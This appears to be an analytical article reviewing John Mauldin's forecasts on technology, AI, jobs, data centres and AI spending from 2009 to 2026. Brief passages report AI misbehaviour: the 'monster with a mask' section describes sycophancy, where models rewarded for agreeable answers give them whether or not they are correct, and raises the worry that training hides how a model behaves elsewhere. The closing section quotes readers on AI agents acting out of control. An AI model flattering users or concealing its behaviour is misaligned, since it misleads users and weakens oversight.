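His November 2009 letter is the best guide to those waves in his own words. It covers seven fields, though they may not be exactly the seven he listed in New York. The table adds details from his 2005 and 2010 letters.

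| Field | What Mauldin expected | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Communications | Five billion people with a phone or internet access by 2015, and cheap, fast wireless for most of the world by about 2019 | Nearly right. Mobile phones reached five billion people in 2017, and about three quarters of the world is online. |
| Medicine | Gene and stem cell treatments, new organs grown from a patient's skin cells, and a cure for Alzheimer's disease | Doctors can treat sickle cell disease by editing genes. Alzheimer's drugs only slow the disease, and nobody can yet grow a patient a new liver. |
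| Energy | Superior electric cars, and a world that no longer cares about oil by 2029 | About a quarter of new cars are electric, but the world still burns roughly 100 million barrels of oil a day. |
| Nanotechnology | New industries, though molecular machines were at least 20 years off | His doubts were justified. Nanoscale materials are common, but machines that build objects atom by atom do not exist. |
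| Robotics | An important industry in the 2020s, including household helpers | Robots are common in factories and warehouses, and driverless taxis work in several cities. Household helpers lag behind. |
| Artificial intelligence | New industries, but no intellectual conversation from household robots | It has far exceeded his forecast. AI systems converse, write software and prove new theorems. |
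| Virtual reality | A huge entertainment business | It is still mainly for gamers, and Meta has lost tens of billions of dollars on it. |

He was mostly right about which fields would matter, but less reliable about how soon and in what form. The 20 years run until 2031, so some of the waves could still arrive.

The two halves of the talk are consistent if the new technologies make or save enough money to pay for what governments have promised. In his 2009 letter, for example, Mauldin put Alzheimer's at 5% to 7% of US health costs and thought that curing it would fix a large part of the health budget. Health care took about 18% of GDP, so a cure would have saved about 1% of GDP, with only some of that going to the government. By comparison, the federal deficit in 2011 was more than 8% of GDP. Longer lives would also make pensions more expensive, as he had told readers in 2005. Most of the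 money would therefore have to come from the economic growth that new industries created.

The economist Tyler Cowen gave the Summit a much less hopeful view of growth. He had argued in *The Great Stagnation*, published that January, that America had used up its easy gains, such as free land and the first big rise in schooling, and that innovation had slowed since the early 1970s. Productivity data for the rest of the decade supported his view, as US output per hour grew by a little over 1% a year in the 2010s, about half the average rate since the Second World War.

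Mauldin's economic forecasts were closer to Cowen's view than to the Millennium Wave. He expected the greatest period of change in history, yet he forecast growth of only about 2% for the same years. He could reconcile the two by arguing that debt and ageing would offset much of the gain, or that official figures did not include it.

Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, spoke about how to make AI do what people want. It is unclear whether Mauldin raised the risk of losing control of AI, but it was not a main concern in his letters on technology. In 2005 he feared runaway nanomachines but reported Kurzweil's forecast of self-aware computers without alarm. In 2010 he imagined computers designing smarter computers and asked only what it would mean if one refused, whereas people who worry about control are more concerned about what happens if the computers continue designing them.

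### The transformation letters of 2014

In January 2014 Mauldin gave his optimism a new name, the "Human Transformation Revolution", and used it to answer Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University whom he wrongly called a Nobel laureate. Gordon thought that electricity, the combustion engine and other great inventions of the late 19th century had raised living standards in ways that could happen only once. He said that because the economy had become so much larger, new inventions would have to be eight times as important to have the same effect.

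In *Forecast 2014*, Mauldin (2014) replied that eight times as many inventions would do just as well. James Watt had perhaps a dozen scientists in Europe who could understand his work on the steam engine, while the modern world had tens of thousands of people as able as Watt and ten million entrepreneurs. Mauldin gave the example of a machine that thinned a 15-acre lettuce field in three hours, a job that took 50 workers two days. He wrote that it would make lettuce slightly cheaper and few people would notice, but thousands of such improvements would add up.

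More inventors might bring more growth, but they do not guarantee it. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that it took 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it had in the early 1970s. If ideas become harder to find at that rate, the world needs many more inventors just to keep growing at the same pace.

Mauldin also used the January letter to advertise a new technology newsletter by his colleague Patrick Cox. It promised special reports on BioTime, a stem cell company that had read both men's genomes and stored their cells. He also praised Bexion, a private company in which he disclosed a small investment, for a molecule that he said cured every cancer it touched in mice. He wrote that the drug might not work in people. He told readers that human trials would start in a few months, but they did not begin until 2016.

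In *The Age of Transformation*, published in June, Mauldin (2014) returned to the two halves of his 2011 talk, describing a race between the wealth inventors could create and the wealth governments could destroy. Drawing on Schumpeter's idea of creative destruction, in which new products and firms displace old ones, he warned that many good jobs would disappear and that workers would have to learn new skills. He wrote that no industry would be safe, including telephone companies and electric utilities.

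His forecasts in this letter were some of his best. He expected solar power to compete with fossil fuels on cost within ten years, which it did in many places. He also expected artificial intelligence to become mainstream by the end of the decade, which was slightly early, since most people first used a useful chatbot after 2022. He wrote that within 20 years people would be able to ask expert systems in the cloud about any subject and direct several of them to work together. People could do both by 2026, eight years earlier than he predicted.

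He was more worried about AI by then, but his concern was still how people would use it. He recommended *Kill Decision*, Daniel Suarez's novel about drones and AI, as the scariest book he had ever read, and said the possibilities in it were real.

Mauldin also wrote about an "economic singularity" in 2014, but the term referred to the effects of excessive debt. He had introduced it in October 2012, taking "singularity" from the physics of black holes, where standard equations stop working. He argued that too much debt could make economic models fail in a similar way, so that neither stimulus nor austerity would have the usual effect. In his view, a country reached the point of no return when bond investors lost confidence in it. In *We Are Approaching The Economic Singularity*, Mauldin (2014) thought the United States could still escape by cutting its deficit gradually, by about 1% of GDP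 a year, because eliminating it all at once would cause a depression. The deficit fell faster than that, to below 3% of GDP by 2015, and then began to rise again.

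## Views on artificial intelligence, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, Mauldin was hopeful about artificial intelligence but wary of the excitement around it. *Artificially Intelligent*, a Mauldin Economics newsletter issue about that spring's conference, gives his usual view that market manias "go too high, but they aren't imaginary". In his view, the benefits tend to be real but take longer to arrive than most investors can tolerate. He thought AI might be an exception because it was improving quickly and already had uses that paid for themselves.

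Mauldin's main guide was Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, whose venture capital firm, 8VC, invests in AI. Lonsdale described a language model as a statistical engine for predicting the next word, and said that at a large enough scale it "feels like it's reasoning". Mauldin told readers to note that wording. He thought it unclear whether the machine was reasoning or only seemed to be, since nobody has an objective definition of thought.

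Lonsdale expected AI to raise measured productivity in the second half of the decade. He gave the example of medical billing, which costs the United States more than $250 billion a year, and said AI had made it at least twice as efficient. Mauldin told readers that medical billing was one of Lonsdale's major ventures.

### The monster with a mask

A section of the same letter called "The Monster with a Mask" describes a talk by Ben Hunt, who studies how powerful people use stories to influence opinion. Hunt showed a cartoon of an ugly creature holding up a human mask, with a small smiling face in front. It was probably a version of the "shoggoth", a drawing that AI researchers had shared since late 2022 and that is named after an H. P. Lovecraft monster.

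Each part of the drawing stands for a stage in making a chatbot. The creature is the model after training on an enormous amount of text. The mask is fine-tuning, further training on selected examples, which makes the model's answers more human. The smile is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the answers and training makes the kind they like more common. Hunt called the creature an "alien" and most wanted the audience to remember that its makers had designed it to please them.

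Mauldin told readers to "check everything the AI says", because a model that people reward for agreeable answers will produce them whether or not they are correct. AI researchers call this fault sycophancy and treat it as a safety problem. Mauldin did not discuss a deeper worry that the cartoon also illustrates, that such training improves what users see without revealing how the model might behave in other circumstances. He wrote that people would need new ways to deal with "these alien creatures" and was confident they would find them.

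### A useful tool, and a panic about software

Mauldin hardly used AI until early 2026 because it did not make him more productive. He had changed his mind because of the newest models by March 7, when he sent out *AI and Creative Destruction*. He compared using them to texting someone who might become a good friend and was also "a world-class expert on everything". Two years earlier, he had reminded readers that a chatbot was not a person, however friendly it seemed.

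Much of the letter was about a memo by Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, who had asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to explain recent progress in AI. The memo distinguished AI that assists a worker from AI that replaces one. To use the second kind, a person sets a goal and describes the finished product, and the AI does the work, checks it and delivers it. An assistant is worth only the time it saves, but a replacement may be worth most of a salary. The memo put the market for assistants at $50 billion and the market for replacements at several trillion dollars.

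Claude's answer to Mauldin's question about reasoning was that if a program can do the work of a research associate paid $200,000 a year, the employer has no reason to care whether it is "really" thinking. A chatbot's account of its own value is weak evidence of that value, but the point about employers is right.

Software shares had just fallen sharply, and Citrini Research had published a scenario, written as if from two years in the future, in which AI made software a cheap commodity and destroyed millions of jobs. Mauldin sided with the venture capital firm a16z, which replied that customers pay for more than code. The firm argued that if code were the valuable part, free open-source programs would have ruined the big software companies years ago. It expected AI to hurt some software companies, such as those selling a thin layer over basic functions, but expected the industry as a whole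 to grow.

He called the reply "a GREAT READ" and its writers "my friends". They also had a financial interest, since a16z invests heavily in software and AI. The argument about code is good, but it does not show how many people the industry will employ. On employment, Mauldin cited Salesforce, which said AI was doing half its work yet had grown from 76,000 to 83,000 employees in a year. He did not mention that Salesforce had bought Informatica, which had about 5,000 employees, in November 2025. Salesforce's chief executive had also said that AI let him cut customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000.

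### Cowen and Lonsdale at the May 2026 conference

Tyler Cowen, who had spoken about stagnation at the 2011 Summit, was now predicting a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. In *The Future Arrives Unevenly*, Mauldin (2026) reported Cowen's forecast that AIs would mostly run a new set of companies, with a few human entrepreneurs overseeing them. The rewards would go to people who take initiative rather than follow rules. Cowen's example was a Cornell graduate who would once have become a law partner earning $1.5 million a year, but would now work in energy in Houston for $300,000.

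Cowen also thought that an extra half a percentage point of annual productivity growth would stop US debt from spiralling, and cited an estimate that the debt would level off at about 124% of GDP. This is plausible, but only some of the improvement comes directly from a larger economy. With debt near 100% of GDP, half a point more growth lowers the ratio by about half a point a year, while official projections show it rising by about two points a year. The rest has to come from tax revenue, which increases as the economy grows. Congress would have to leave that money unspent, and interest rates could not rise much.

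Mauldin at first called that half point "the margin between fiscal crisis and Muddle Through". Two weeks later, in *The G-Shaped Economy*, Mauldin (2026) was "less certain". He thought Cowen might be right that AI would prevent the worst, but he still expected a bond market crisis eventually.

Lonsdale said that the working class had become twice as wealthy within one generation of the Industrial Revolution, and that AI would do at least as much. Workers' large gains came later than he said. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in 2009 that output per British worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Lonsdale also said that productivity was already doubling or tripling in areas that account for about half of service-sector wages. There is little sign of this in the national figures Mauldin gave in August, which had productivity growing 1.4% a year.

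Mauldin concluded that "there will not be mass unemployment" and told readers to "ignore the doomsayers and embrace the changes". He agreed with Cowen that the main danger was political, because frightened and disoriented people might react badly. He also joked that he would find out personally whether AI could challenge financial writers, a possibility he had raised in 2003.

### The argument about jobs

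Mauldin gave his fullest case in Mauldin Economics' *In Your Backyard*, dated August 28, 2026. He had made much the same argument in March, and it has four steps:

1. Every major technology has eventually created more jobs than it destroyed.
2. AI is another such technology, so it too will create more jobs than it destroys.
3. Earlier workers had generations to adapt, but today's may have less than half of one.
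4. The transition could therefore be painful, above all for young people and office workers, even if the long run is good.

The second step is the weakest. Marks had argued that AI differs in kind from railways, computers and the internet, because those inventions saved labour on tasks people had designed them to do, whereas AI can act by itself and may take on tasks nobody had imagined. Earlier machines left judgement to people, but if AI can exercise it, AI might do both the new jobs and the old ones. A reader of the August letter similarly argued that the car put coachmen out of work but gave jobs to cab drivers, whereas AI removes the driver.

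Mauldin answered in March that creative destruction produces exactly these new tasks. He said nobody knows whether AI will follow the old pattern, but "history says it's a good bet". This mostly repeats the first premise. New tasks helped workers in the past because people had to do them. In May he quoted a better reply from Cowen, who argued that people still prefer to watch human chess players, even though computers play better, and will probably want human artists too. That preference could preserve a good deal of work, but it seems unlikely to save jobs in accounting or insurance.

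Mauldin also thought the process would partly limit itself, because workers are customers and no one has an incentive to reduce consumer spending. But a company that replaces 1,000 workers keeps all the savings and loses only the tiny share of their spending that went to its own products. Each company can therefore have a reason to cut jobs even when all of them would be better off if none did.

Mauldin's evidence on how AI had affected jobs so far was fairly balanced. He relied most on the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, which compared occupations where AI can do many of the tasks with similar ones where it can't. Under this method, a 2% fall in employment in both groups would not count as an effect of AI. The difference in employment was "close to zero", wages had not diverged, and there was no unusual rise in workers changing occupation. The researchers concluded that AI was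 "probably not (yet)" the reason for a weaker labour market.

He contrasted this with a Stanford study that he said had found a 16% fall in entry-level hiring in exposed fields. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen had used records of millions of workers from the payroll company ADP. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes affecting whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. The figure is for employment, not hiring, and Mauldin misstated it further when he wondered what would happen if "16% of the workers in AI-related fields" were gone.

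The two findings are compatible. If young workers make up 8% of an occupation and their number falls by 16%, total employment in the occupation falls by only 1.3%, which a broad comparison could easily miss. Mauldin thought even a small loss could matter because people learn to work in their first jobs and companies find their future managers among new workers. He suggested apprenticeships and new ways of hiring.

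Mauldin was right in August that there was no sign of a general collapse in jobs. But he also reported that only about one in five companies used AI, so the lack of a large effect is less reassuring. One reader objected that nobody can measure the effect on employment of a technology that "hasn't yet achieved its objective".

### The case for data centres

The August letter was the second of two defending AI data centers, which 71% of Americans did not want nearby. The first, Mauldin Economics' *AI In Your Backyard*, was about water and electricity.

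Mauldin said that US data centres used about 17 billion gallons of water for cooling in 2023, or 228 billion including the water used to generate their electricity, and that golf courses use 425 to 493 billion. He claimed that golf used from 24 to more than 100 times as much as data centres "depending on the framing", but by his own figures it uses about 25 to 29 times their cooling water and only about twice their total. His comparison with farming, which uses roughly 27 trillion gallons, was sounder. Readers objected that national totals hide local shortages and that many golf courses use water unfit for drinking. Mauldin had already conceded that data centres in dry regions deserved scrutiny, and he expected new cooling systems to use far less water.

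Mauldin took the electricity problem more seriously. Data centres might use as much as 20% of US power by 2035, up from about 4% in 2023, and some in Texas could not expect a connection until 2031 or 2032. Many developers were therefore generating their own power. Texas had begun offering much earlier connections to developers who agreed to have their supply cut when the grid was short of power. Mauldin hoped that demand from data centres would pay for new nuclear plants.

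On household bills, Mauldin cited the consultancy E3, which found that electricity rates rose least in states where data-centre demand had grown most. A grid costs much the same to maintain however much power it carries. If it costs $1 billion a year, it must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to deliver 10 billion kilowatt-hours, but only 8 cents to deliver 12.5 billion. Higher demand lowers rates this way only while the grid has spare capacity. In the grid that serves much of the mid-Atlantic, E3 attributed "only about half" of recent increases in capacity prices, the payments that keep power plants available, to growing demand. Half is still a large increase, because those prices had risen about ninefold in a single auction in 2024.

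The best evidence on local jobs came from a study of about 1,500 data centres and 52 cancelled projects. In counties that got their first large data centre, data processing employment rose by 56% over ten years compared with counties where developers had cancelled one. The comparison is sensible because both groups had attracted a developer. But data processing employs few people in most counties, and a county with 200 such jobs would gain only 112. Wages across the county hardly moved, as Mauldin reported. He also cited 74,000 jobs a year in Virginia, a figure from the state legislature's auditors, who found that most of the benefit came during construction.

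His last argument was competition with China. A country that refuses to build data centres, he wrote, "just decides someone else builds it first", and he thought American leadership in AI was essential for defence. At the conference, Lonsdale had suggested that China was encouraging opposition to American data centres. He compared this to Russia, which he said had once funded European green parties to prevent fracking. Mauldin endorsed the warning without giving evidence of Chinese involvement. Readers who described specific disputes complained instead that officials had signed secrecy agreements and that residents learned of the plans late.

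### Who will pay for it

Mauldin questioned the spending on AI before he defended data centers. In *Numbers Behaving Badly*, Mauldin (2025) noted that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend almost $7 trillion between 2026 and 2030. He asked how they could ever earn enough to justify it, and warned that the whole economy depended on the AI boom succeeding.

In June 2026 Mauldin also warned that being right about a technology and making money from it "are two different things", citing a lesson that the *Wall Street Journal* columnist Andy Kessler had drawn from the internet bubble. Global Crossing laid undersea cables in the late 1990s and based its revenue forecasts on the high prices of the time. Competitors laid their own cables, prices fell by more than 90%, and the company went bankrupt although demand for the internet was real. The price of AI output had already fallen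 by 90% since ChatGPT appeared, though customers were using so much more that their total bills were rising.

By August he was more reassuring. He quoted the energy analyst Mark Mills, who compares a data centre to a warehouse whose owner can install new chips as they arrive while the older ones go on producing cheaper output. Kessler's prices are a problem for this argument because an old chip can produce only so much. If the price of its output falls by 90%, its revenue falls by nearly as much unless better software gets more out of it. A useful building also does not guarantee that its owner can repay the loan, as Global Crossing's investors found. Mauldin accepted that some companies would recover only a fraction of what they spent, but thought nobody could tell which.

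Mauldin returned to the subject in two letters, "When Will AI Meet Cash Flow Reality?" (16 October) and "AI: Where Will the Money Come From?" (23 October). Lenders were asking similar questions. His friend Ed Yardeni, a usually bullish economist, described high borrowing costs, uncertain returns and doubts about the supply of capital as a "potentially toxic trifecta". In *Is AI Useless?*, Yardeni (2026) wrote that lenders still trusted the largest technology companies but not the heavily indebted firms that build data centres. In *The Big Problem With AI*, Baker (2026) put the yield on long-term debt above 16% for CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, and near 9% for Oracle.

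Oracle spent $23.7 billion more cash than it took in during its 2026 financial year and owed nearly $130 billion, according to figures from Ed Zitron, a technology writer critical of the AI boom, reported in Fortune (2026). The strain extended beyond weaker companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *America’s biggest companies are burning cash on AI. It’s risky for everyone* (2026) cited projections that five leading AI companies would spend more cash than they generated in 2027. Mauldin's August 2025 question was therefore a good one, and the later comparison with a warehouse did not answer it.

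### AI risk and regulation

Mauldin has written little about whether people could lose control of AI. In his main AI letters from May 2024 to August 2026, he does not himself discuss misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) or human extinction. He may have done so elsewhere, and the omission does not mean he thinks the risk is small.

Mauldin came closest to discussing control of AI in 2024, when he asked Lonsdale whether AI would replace the need for humans and whether the Singularity was near. Lonsdale said the test was whether AI had become better at improving itself than everyone at OpenAI. He said many people in the field saw a good chance of that within 15 years, but he expected progress to come in bursts and then level off, and he was not worried about the next decade. Mauldin liked this view and thought there would be "time to muddle through the problems". By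 March 2026 he was writing that progress was accelerating and would get faster still, but he did not return to what that meant for control.

Some of Mauldin's readers were concerned about AI acting out of control. One, commenting on the second August letter, said a nephew in the industry was "frankly terrified" by AI agents doing so. Another wrote that AI, unlike personal computers, had gone rogue.

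In August, Mauldin proposed rules requiring developers to keep data centres away from housing, settle the water supply before starting work and show that other customers would not pay for the centres' power. He preferred faster permits to a moratorium. In these letters, he did not propose international controls on AI like those he had wanted on nanotechnology in 2005.
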